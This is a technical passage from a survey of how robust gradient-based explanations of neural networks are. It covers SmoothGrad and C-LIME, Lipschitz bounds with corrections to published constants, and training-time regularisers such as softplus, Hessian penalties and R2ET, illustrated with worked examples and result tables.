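*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that SmoothGrad agrees in expectation with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME makes copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, records the model's output for each and fits a linear function by least squares. Unlike ordinary LIME, it does not weight the copies by distance, sort features into bins or favour explanations with few features.

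With one feature and $a = x + \sigma Z$, the fitted slope is the covariance of $a$ and $f(a)$ divided by $\sigma^2$. Integration by parts turns this into an average derivative:

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z\,f(x + \sigma Z)]}{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}[f'(x + \sigma Z)].$$

The last step is Stein's lemma, which holds because the derivative of the bell curve $e^{-z^2/2}$ is $-z\,e^{-z^2/2}$. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ with $\sigma = 1$, both methods give temperature a score of 0.08, because a straight line fitted to a wide part of a V, centred near the bottom, is almost flat.

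The theorem is stated for all functions, which is too broad. The equality holds for Lipschitz models such as ordinary neural networks, but not for decision trees. For example, a model that outputs 1 above normal temperature and 0 below it has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0, while C-LIME gives 0.40 at the step for $\sigma = 1$.

Where it does hold, an auditor who can only query a model's outputs can estimate the SmoothGrad explanation, though this usually takes more samples. In experiments with small networks on one synthetic and two real datasets, the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations became close at about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad stabilised with fewer samples than C-LIME.

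### How fast an averaged explanation can change

Suppose no gradient of the model is longer than $M$. The SmoothGrad explanations of $x$ and $x'$ are averages of the same gradients under two bell curves, $p_x$ and $p_{x'}$, with different centres. Their difference is therefore at most $M$ times the total area between the curves:

$$\|\phi_\sigma(x) - \phi_\sigma(x')\| \le M \int |p_x(a) - p_{x'}(a)|\,da.$$

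For two Gaussians whose centres are a distance $t$ apart, this area is $2\,[2\Phi(t/2\sigma) - 1]$. The slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the area is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;t/\sigma$. The expected SmoothGrad explanation therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{M}{\sigma} \approx 0.80\,\frac{M}{\sigma}.$$

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues incorrectly give $M/(2\sigma)$ instead. In their Lemma 5, they call the whole area between the curves "total variation", but then apply a form of Pinsker's inequality that bounds only half of that area. Correcting this step gives $M/\sigma$, and computing the area directly gives the smaller constant above.

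The function $|x|$ shows that the printed constant is too small. Its gradients have length 1, so the printed constant is $0.5/\sigma$, but its SmoothGrad explanation, $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$, has a slope of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. This slope equals the corrected constant, so no smaller constant works for all models. In the two-feature model with $\sigma = 1$, where $M \approx 1.12$, the printed constant is 0.56, the corrected one is 0.89 and the true one is 0.80. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues are still right that averaging makes the explanation Lipschitz, with a constant proportional to $1/\sigma$.

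The constant does not depend on the number of features, but the distance between two inputs can grow as features are added. Two gradients differ by at most $2M$, so the bound is informative only for inputs less than about $2.5\sigma$ apart. For example, suppose a colour image has 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and $\sigma = 0.15$. If one value changes by one brightness step of 1/255, the explanation can change by at most about $0.02M$. If all 150,528 values change by one step, the new image is about 1.5 from the original, or ten times $\sigma$, and the bound is uninformative. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight steps at every pixel, so this guarantee does not rule them out.

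An auditor also needs a value for $M$, which is the Lipschitz constant of the model and can be astronomically overestimated for a deep network. If the output is a probability, there is a way around this. The second derivative of the blurred model in any one direction is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma Z)\,(Z_1^2 - 1)]}{\sigma^2},$$

where $Z_1$ is the component of the noise in that direction. An output between 0 and 1 makes this largest when $f$ is 1 wherever $Z_1^2 > 1$ and 0 elsewhere, which gives $0.48/\sigma^2$. The most negative value has the same size. So the expected SmoothGrad explanation of a continuous model with outputs between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.48/\sigma^2$, however steep the model is.

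### When sampling noise exceeds the change

These guarantees apply to the average over unlimited samples. A user averages only $n$ samples, which gives a root-mean-square error of at most $M/\sqrt{n}$ for any number of features. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ with $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 50$, the temperature score is 0.08 but its standard error is about 0.14, so about one run in four gives temperature the wrong sign.

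This matters even more when measuring robustness. If the software draws fresh noise for each input, the difference between two explanations has a standard error of 0.20, but the true change between $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$ is only 0.16. A search for the largest change over many neighbours will then tend to select the draws with the largest sampling errors. The local Lipschitz estimate is affected most, as it is with LIME. For a neighbour 0.01 away, sampling noise alone contributes a ratio of about 20, the same as the value for the raw gradient, although the true value is at most 0.80.

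An auditor can remove much of this noise by using the same draws $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for both inputs. Only pairs of copies that land on opposite sides of the kink then contribute to the difference, and its standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 730 shared draws or 5,000 fresh ones.

Sharing draws does not make the computed explanation Lipschitz. With the draws fixed, SmoothGrad is the gradient of an average of 50 shifted copies of the model, each with a kink. The explanation therefore has 50 jumps of 0.04 instead of one jump of 2, spaced about 0.05 degrees apart near normal temperature. The local Lipschitz value is unbounded next to each jump, so max-sensitivity is the safer measure here. If the deployed software draws fresh noise every time, users also see variation between runs that shared draws hide, so an auditor still has to report that variation separately.

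To test robustness, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues compared each test input with 10 close neighbours and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average of these changes shrank towards zero as they used more samples, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off at about 200. The expected explanation does not depend on the number of samples, so the decline came from less sampling noise. Fifty samples may be enough for a picture, where viewers ignore small errors in single pixels, but too few for a robustness test.

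### Smoothing and infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about averaging any explanation, with weights $k(x, z)$ on the inputs $z$ around $x$. Write $\phi_k$ for the averaged explanation. The first theorem limits its max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, z, r)\,k(x, z)\,dz.$$

The bound holds for Gaussian weights because moving $x$ moves every noisy copy by the same amount. The change in the average is therefore the average of the copies' changes, and each of these is at most the max-sensitivity at that copy's location. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ with $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, 16% of the copies are close enough to the kink to have a max-sensitivity of 2, so the bound is 0.32. The actual value is half that, because a single shift carries copies across the kink from only one side.

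The theorem compares the smoothed explanation with the average sensitivity of the neighbourhood, which may be higher than the sensitivity at $x$. A patient at $(0.5, 0)$ is too far from the kink for a change of 0.2 to affect the gradient explanation. After smoothing with $\sigma = 1$, the same change can alter the explanation by 0.15, because averaging spreads the instability concentrated near the kink over a wider group of patients.

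The second theorem concerns infidelity, measured as the mean squared gap between predicted and actual changes in the output:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi, z)\,k(x, z)\,dz.$$

$C_1$ is small if the difference between the model's responses to perturbations at $z$ and at $x$ is small compared with the errors of the explanations. $C_2$ is at most 1, and is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations cancel when averaged.

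Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. But the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4. At $C_1 = 0.5$, the right-hand side is negative, but a mean squared gap cannot be negative. Even when $C_1$ is below 1/4, the theorem shows an improvement only if $C_2$ is less than $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6.

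A small repair extends the range. Consider three root-mean-square quantities over the neighbourhood:

- $A$ is the gap between what the explanation at $z$ predicts and how the model responds at $z$.
- $B$ is the difference between the model's responses at $z$ and at $x$.
- $E$ is the gap between what the explanation at $z$ predicts and how the model responds at $x$.

By the triangle inequality, $E \le A + B$. The definition of $C_1$ gives $B \le \sqrt{C_1}\,E$, so $A \ge (1 - \sqrt{C_1})\,E$ whenever $C_1 < 1$. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most $C_2 E^2$, and $A^2$ is the average infidelity in the theorem. The denominator can therefore be $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, which is positive over the whole range that Yeh and colleagues state. The condition is demanding at the upper end of that range, where $C_1 = 0.5$ and $C_2$ must be below 0.09 to show any improvement.

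With either denominator, the theorem compares the smoothed explanation's infidelity at $x$ with the original explanation's average infidelity around $x$. Yeh and colleagues say this average is usually very close to the original explanation's infidelity at $x$, but the two can differ more near a kink.

Their experiments mostly show both measures improving:

| Explanation and data | Max-sensitivity before and after | Infidelity before and after |
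|---|---|---|
| Gradient, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication, handwritten digits | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| Gradient times input, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| Integrated Gradients, small photographs | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
| Gradient times input, large photographs (ImageNet) | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

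Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures for all explanations and datasets, but the sensitivity of the gradient explanation on CIFAR-10 did not change. The reduction in infidelity ranged from more than half on the digits to under 1% for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10.

The improvement is plausible because the test perturbations were large. Yeh and colleagues replaced the digits with a noisy baseline and removed whole squares from the photographs. Over such large changes, an average slope can predict the output better than the slope at one point. An explanation they designed to minimise infidelity scored much lower still on that measure, at 0.51 on the digits.

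### Slow and fast variation

Averaging a gradient over nearby inputs reduces its fast variation. For example, the model $\sin(kx)$ varies faster when $k$ is larger. Its gradient is $k\cos(kx)$, so taking the gradient magnifies fast variation. Averaging with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the gradient by $e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2}$, which is close to 1 when $k$ is small and close to 0 when $k$ is large. In signal processing, this is called a low-pass filter.

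Suppose a risk score is $\sin(x) + 0.01\sin(100x)$. The ripple changes the risk by at most 0.01, but its slope is as large as that of the main wave. Averaging with $\sigma = 0.05$ reduces the ripple's slope by a factor of more than 250,000 and the main wave's by 0.1%. This is welcome if one considers the ripple an accident of training, but someone debugging the model may be looking for it. Smilkov and colleagues themselves allowed that noisy maps might be faithful descriptions of what a network does.

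*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) combines the two effects. The gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency $k$ and the noise damps the high-frequency ones, so together they emphasise a band of frequencies around $k = 1/\sigma$. Changing $\sigma$ moves this band, which may change the features the explanation highlights.

Their analysis is exact for the signed average but not for SmoothGrad-Squared, to which they mainly apply it. For squares, they use a formula in which a wave contributes in proportion to $k^2 e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$, which vanishes as the noise grows. The true average for $\sin(kx)$ is

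$$\frac{k^2}{2}\left(1 + e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}\cos(2kx)\right),$$

which tends to $k^2/2$. Squared slopes cannot cancel, so averaging does not remove fast variation from SmoothGrad-Squared. In the risk score above, the ripple still accounts for half of the squared score at high noise levels.

The same formula underlies their proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can contradict itself. They take two pixels that contribute equally in total, one through a slow wave with frequency $k_i$ and the other through a fast wave with frequency $k_j$. According to the formula, the fast pixel ranks first at low noise and the slow one at high noise, with the switch at

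$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\ln(k_j/k_i)}{k_j^2 - k_i^2}.$$

The printed proof puts the threshold on $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$ and gives the same inequality for both cases. More seriously, the formula does not describe SmoothGrad-Squared.

The conclusion is still true, and a small example proves it without the formula. Suppose only fever raises the risk, so the model is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.8\,x_2$. At $x_1 = 0.1$, the average squared slope for temperature is the share of noisy copies above normal, $\Phi(0.1/\sigma)$, which is 0.98 at $\sigma = 0.05$ and 0.54 at $\sigma = 1$. The second reading always scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Temperature is therefore the more important feature at the lower noise level, and the second reading is more important at the higher one. The signed average has the same problem. In the earlier two-feature model, temperature scores 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.05$ and 0.08 at $\sigma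 = 1$, while the second reading stays at 0.5.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies. The first chooses the $\sigma$ whose frequency band best matches the classifier, but its criterion relies on the faulty formula. The second, SpectralLens, averages the squared explanations over many noise levels, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. In the fever example, SpectralLens scores temperature 0.63 and the second reading 0.64. The contradictory rankings become a near-tie, and a reader who sees only these two scores cannot tell that the ranking depended on the noise level. The user must also still choose a range of noise levels in place of a single one.

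### Choosing the noise

Under the Lipschitz guarantee, a user can keep the change in the explanation within radius $r$ below a tolerance $\tau$ by choosing $\sigma \ge 0.80\,M r/\tau$. In the two-feature model, a tolerance of 0.1 at a radius of 0.2 requires a $\sigma$ of about 1.8 degrees. The temperature score for the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ is then only 0.04, so this much averaging nearly removes temperature from the explanation. A hospital concerned about thermometer errors of 0.1 degrees has more reason to set $\sigma$ to 0.1 and accept that the explanation will still change a good deal near normal temperature.

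In images, noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. A black pixel falls below it in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to such values and puts the proportion at up to 12.62%. It proposes adapting the sampling to the valid range, but clipping each copy back into the range is simpler. Clipping preserves the Lipschitz guarantee, since the model's gradient at each clipped copy still has length at most $M$, but the average is no longer exactly the gradient of the Gaussian-blurred model.

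The copies are only loosely "nearby". With $\sigma = 0.15$, a typical copy of the 224-by-224 colour image is at a distance of 58 from the original, nearly 40 times as far as an image in which every value has moved by one brightness step. In the test by Kiourti and colleagues, much weaker noise made a network misclassify most copies of an image, so SmoothGrad may average over many misclassified copies.

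*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which randomly perturbs the network's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both. The Lipschitz guarantee does not hold for NoiseGrad. The hidden units of the two-feature model have no constant terms, so every copy with perturbed weights still has its kink at $x_1 = 0$, and the averaged explanation jumps there.

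Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution as one of five choices that define an attribution, and ask studies to report it. For SmoothGrad, this means reporting the type of noise, its level in each feature's units and any clipping. Studies should also report the number of samples and whether every input used the same noise draws.

### Medians and vision transformers

A few extreme gradients can dominate a mean, so Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, estimate the median instead. Their method, MeTFA, explains several noisy copies of the input, sorts the scores for each feature and computes a confidence interval for the median. It then averages only the scores inside the interval. The interval also shows which scores are uncertain, and it is valid with as few as 10 samples.

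On the image classifier ResNet-50, MeTFA's explanations varied 2% to 11% less than SmoothGrad's when both used the same noise. But a median has no Lipschitz guarantee. In the two-feature model with $\sigma = 1$, 54% of the copies of the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ have a temperature slope of $+1$, so the median slope is $+1$, while at $(-0.1, 0)$ the median is $-1$. MeTFA therefore converges to the original gradient explanation as the number of samples grows, with its max-sensitivity of 2.

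For vision transformers, which split an image into patches and weigh them against one another, averaging gradients seems to achieve little. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, measured how often an explanation's highest-scoring location fell on the right object. On one transformer, DeiT-III, the rate was 30.0% for the gradient times the input, 31.5% for SmoothGrad and 65.8% for their own method, DAVE.

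DAVE first removes part of the gradient. A transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input, as in $f(x) = w(x)\,x$. The derivative is $w(x) + w'(x)\,x$, and DAVE keeps only $w(x)$, because the second term can vary wildly. It then computes attributions for 50 copies of the image with small rotations and Gaussian noise, rotates each attribution back, averages them, and multiplies the result by the input. The success rates measure whether the explanation points at the object, not how robust it is. The averaged quantity also doesn't measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, as the gradient does. For $f(x) = x^2$, written as $x$ times $x$, DAVE keeps a weight of $x$, but the output changes at a rate of $2x$.

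## Regularising the model during training

SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the model that nobody uses for predictions. Regularisation makes the model used for predictions smoother, so its plain gradient is an exact local explanation with no sampling noise. However, regularisation lowers accuracy, lengthens training or does both.

### Softplus in place of ReLU

Attackers use softplus as a temporary stand-in for ReLU, but it also works as a defence. In the two-feature model with $\beta = 2$, the temperature score becomes $\tanh(x_1)$, which is about 0.10 at $x_1 = 0.1$ instead of 1. Its slope is greatest at zero, where it equals $\beta/2 = 1$, so max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.2 falls from 2 to 0.20. If we scale every attribution to length 1, max-sensitivity still falls from 1.79 to 0.39. But softplus raises the bottom of the V, so the risk score at $(0.1, 0)$ increases from 0.10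 to about 0.70.

Whether the new explanation is faithful depends on which model makes the predictions. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the explanation using softplus with $\beta$ around 1, while still making predictions with the ReLU network. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each per sample. But the hospital would then explain a risk of 0.1 with the slope of a model that gives 0.70, the same mismatch as before.

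The resemblance to SmoothGrad is exact in one case. For a network with a single unit, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)] = \nabla\, \mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w \cdot x),$$

if the noise $\epsilon$ along $w$ has the density $\beta / (e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2})^2$. This is a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a Gaussian with $\sigma \approx 1.74/\beta$. The result carries over to the two-feature model because both of its units lie along the temperature axis. Softplus with $\beta = 2$ gives a temperature score of 0.100 and SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.87$ gives 0.092, and both smoothed models put the risk at 0.70. For deeper networks there is no such proof, only the observation that the two kinds of map look alike.

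Using softplus for the predictions as well requires training with it from the start. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, using ResNet-50 and ten classes of photographs. The network trained with softplus reached 75% accuracy, against 77% with ReLU. When they replaced ReLU with softplus after training, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

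A small $\beta$ does not guarantee a smooth model, because training can undo the smoothing. For example, $\mathrm{softplus}_2(50x)/50$ is the same function as $\mathrm{softplus}_{100}(x)$, so larger weights in one layer and smaller ones in the next can restore the sharp bend. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) points out this equivalence but reports that this did not happen in networks trained from scratch, whose weights stayed about the same size at every $\beta$.

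### Penalising the Hessian and the weights

The Hessian limits how fast a gradient explanation can change, so the same 2020 paper adds its size to the training loss $\mathcal{L}_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2.$$

The sum runs over the training inputs, $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing every entry takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A random estimate avoids this. If the entries of $u$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, then $\mathbb{E}[u_i u_j]$ is 1 for $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and therefore

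$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hu\|^2.$$

The vector $Hu$ is the gradient of the scalar $u \cdot \nabla f(x)$, so each draw of $u$ takes only two backward passes. In the paper's image networks, one draw per image gave a relative error of about 6%. One draw would be far less accurate in the two-feature model, whose Hessian has only one nonzero entry. The penalty needs softplus or another smooth activation, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere and training would have nothing to reduce.

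Weight decay acts on the Hessian indirectly. At every training step it pulls each weight $w$ towards zero,

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_0}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To see why this helps, take a network with one hidden layer of softplus units, input weights $w_k$ and output weights $v_k$. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so

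$$\|H\| \le \frac{\beta}{4} \sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|^2.$$

For the two-feature model, the right-hand side is $\beta/2$, which equals the steepest slope of the temperature score. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a version of this bound for deeper networks. It multiplies the weight norms of all the layers and is extremely loose. For six layers with weight norms of about 30, their network's average, the bound on the Hessian norm exceeds $10^{18}$, but they measured about 500.

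For ReLU networks, they prove that the weights limit how large each jump in the gradient can be, but not how close it can be to the input.

To test the three methods, they trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to every test image. They then correlated the explanations before and after:

| Training | Test accuracy | Correlation of explanations |
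|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay (λ = 0.0005) | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, strong weight decay (λ = 0.01) | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Moderate weight decay, softplus with β = 10 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Moderate weight decay, softplus with β = 0.5 | 85.4% | 0.67 |
| The β = 10 network with a weak Hessian penalty (ζ = 10⁻⁶) | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| The same with a stronger penalty (ζ = 10⁻⁴) | 86.5% | 0.88 |
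| The same with a very strong penalty (ζ = 10⁻²) | 82.7% | 0.90 |

The Hessian penalty gave the best trade-off between explanation stability and accuracy. A weak penalty raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. A stronger one raised the correlation to 0.88 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Beyond that, accuracy fell quickly with almost no gain in correlation. The network with the weak penalty also gave more stable explanations under other explanation methods. For Integrated Gradients, for instance, the correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.53 for the plain ReLU network.

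Correlation ignores scale, so these gains do not come from shrinking all the scores together. But the noise added to the images is random, even though the paper calls it adversarial. The figures therefore describe a typical change rather than the worst one. The correlations also use the absolute values of the scores, which hides reversals of sign.

### A penalty that works with ReLU

Wang and colleagues wanted a curvature penalty that does not need a new activation function. Their Smooth Surface Regularization adds a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of

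$$\tilde{H} = J\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\,J^\top$$

to the training loss. Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $J$ holds the gradients of the logits. This matrix is the Hessian of the loss, as opposed to that of a logit. It is not zero for a ReLU network because the conversion of logits into probabilities is curved even where the logits are flat. Wang and colleagues report more robust attributions without a significant loss of accuracy.

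However, the formula leaves out the kinks. Suppose the two-feature risk score is the logit for "high risk" and the other logit is fixed at 0. The largest eigenvalue is then $p(1 - p)\,\|\nabla f\|^2$. This is $0.249 \times 1.25 \approx 0.31$ at $(0.1, 0)$ and nearly the same at $(0.001, 0)$, although the reversal is a hundred times closer there. Training can reduce the penalty without removing the kink, either by shortening the gradient or by making predictions more confident, since $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

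### Training on attacks and attributions

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst one nearby:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model and $y$ for the correct label. To first order, the inner maximum is $\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|$. So this too is mainly a penalty on the length of the gradient, which fits the mixed results for explanations that Chen, Huang and colleagues found. It is also slow if every step of training includes a long search for $\delta$.

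*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty on attributions to the training objective. It computes the Integrated Gradients of the loss from the training input $x$, as the baseline, to a nearby $x'$, and penalises the largest sum of absolute scores that any such $x'$ produces. The signed scores always sum to $\mathcal{L}(x') - \mathcal{L}(x)$, so penalising the signed sum with a weight of 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Using absolute values also penalises scores that cancel in the signed sum. For example, if the risk score is the loss and the patient moves from $(0.1, 0)$ to $(0, 0.2)$, the risk stays at 0.1 and the signed sum is 0, but the scores are $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so the absolute sum is 0.2.

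Even the absolute version is unaffected by the kink. The average slope and every score are zero on the path from $(0.1, 0)$ to $(-0.1, 0)$. If each reading can move by 0.2, the largest absolute total is 0.3, at $(0.3, 0.2)$, the same as it would be if the model were a straight slope with no kink.

Self-explaining networks build the explanation into the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced them in a second paper of 2018, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In the simplest version the model is $f(x) = \theta(x) \cdot x$, where one part of the network computes the coefficients $\theta(x)$ and the user sees these as the explanation. Like the weights that DAVE keeps, these coefficients need not equal the model's slopes. Training therefore includes the penalty

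$$\|\nabla f(x) - \theta(x)\|,$$

which is zero when the stated coefficients equal the model's real slopes. The full method replaces the raw features with concepts that the network learns, and adjusts the penalty accordingly.

A low penalty makes the explanation faithful but not necessarily robust. With coefficients $(\mathrm{sign}(x_1), 0.5)$, the two-feature model satisfies the condition everywhere except at the kink, where the first coefficient still changes sign. If a smooth model satisfies $\nabla f(x) = \theta(x)$ everywhere, then $\nabla f(x) \cdot x = f(x)$, so doubling the input doubles the output. A function with this property that also has a gradient at the origin is linear. In the simplest version, then, a smooth model can satisfy the condition completely only by losing a neural network's ability to model nonlinear relationships, so in practice the developer has to compromise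 between the two.

### Protecting the ranking

All these penalties treat equal changes in any two scores alike, but a reader who sees only the top few features cares much more about changes that alter the ranking. Two nearly tied scores swap places after a tiny change, while the scores $(1, 0.5)$ can change by 0.35 in Euclidean distance before their order reverses. Training that halves the change in an explanation therefore doesn't make the ranking more stable if it also halves the gaps between the scores.

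R2ET widens the gaps. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. With the features numbered from the highest score to the lowest, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\, \sum_{j > k} \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|.$$

The middle term rewards a large gap between each of the top $k$ features and each of the rest. The last term is a Hessian penalty, which keeps the gaps from closing quickly as the input changes. Together they require two extra backward passes per training step, whereas adversarial training may need 40 search steps for every example.

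The reason for combining the two terms is a bound on how far the input must move to change the ranking. Writing $H_i$ for row $i$ of the Hessian, features $i$ and $j$ keep their order for every change in the input smaller than

$$\frac{\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|}.$$

In the softplus model with $\beta = 2$, the second reading scores 0.5 and temperature 0.10. The gap is 0.40 and the denominator is at most 1, so their ratio is at least 0.40 and the order cannot change within that distance of the patient. It changes at a distance of 0.45, where the temperature score reaches 0.5. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper, that minimising the Hessian alone is not enough for a stable ranking. They also tried to maximise this ratio directly, but training hardly converged.

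The next table gives the percentage of top features that stayed in the top group under an attack designed to displace them. That group is the top 8 features for the first three datasets, which are tabular and have 16 to 28 features, and the top 50 for the others.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Brain networks (ADHD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
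| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Largest-eigenvalue penalty | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial training (fast version) | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
| R2ET, gaps and Hessian | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

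Any loss in prediction quality is small because Chen and colleagues kept only models whose AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was within 0.02 of the ordinary model's on these datasets.

On tabular data, the Hessian penalty did slightly worse than no penalty, and the eigenvalue penalty helped only on Adult. On images, the Hessian penalty accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the gap term changed little. Softplus, the simplest method, scored highest on COMPAS and nearly matched the best score on Adult. R2ET's lead is also slightly overstated, because it comes in four variants, two of which are in the table, and the best variant differs between datasets. On Bank, one variant scored 100% and another 80.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving out the Hessian term when there are few features.

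On COMPAS, the number of steps the attacker needed to displace the first top feature had a correlation of 0.89 with "thickness", the average gap between top features and the rest on the way to perturbed inputs. The number of steps had a correlation of only 0.06 with the Hessian norm at the input.

R2ET is not given a correct ranking of features. At each step it reinforces the ranking from the step before, so it may preserve a ranking that arose by chance early in training. If two blood tests carry the same information, an ordinary model might use both equally. R2ET encourages the model to rely more on one, because that widens the gap between their importance scores. The resulting explanation would describe the model accurately, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that the other test is uninformative.

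### Smoothness from the learning rate

Penalising curvature is slow, and Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a high learning rate can have the same effect without extra computation. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $a$ in some weight, a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta a$. If $\eta a$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves the minimum. A learning rate of 0.1 thus rules out minima with a curvature above 20, and a rate of 0.2 rules out those above 10. Training at the edge of stability, just below the learning rate at which training breaks down, therefore leaves only the flattest minima.

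This flatness concerns the weights, while explanations depend on the input. The two are connected because the first layer multiplies one by the other. Let the layer compute $Wx$, and let $u$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the result. The gradient with respect to the weights then has length $\|u\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top u$, so

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

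A model that is insensitive to its weights is therefore insensitive to its input, provided $W$ is not too large. Using a version of this that covers every layer, Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a higher learning rate lowers the expected curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

The proof is incomplete. It compares upper bounds for two learning rates, but a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller value. It also relies on the gap between bound and value shrinking as the rate rises, which works against the conclusion. For example, if a higher rate lowers the bound from 10 to 8 and the gap from 5 to 1, the value rises from 5 to 7. Like the penalty of Wang and colleagues, the proof approximates curvature with a formula that leaves out the kinks.

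The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on ten classes of photographs. They scaled the explanations to length 1 and measured sensitivity as the largest distance an attack could create between two of them, so the maximum possible sensitivity is 2.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: sensitivity |
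|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
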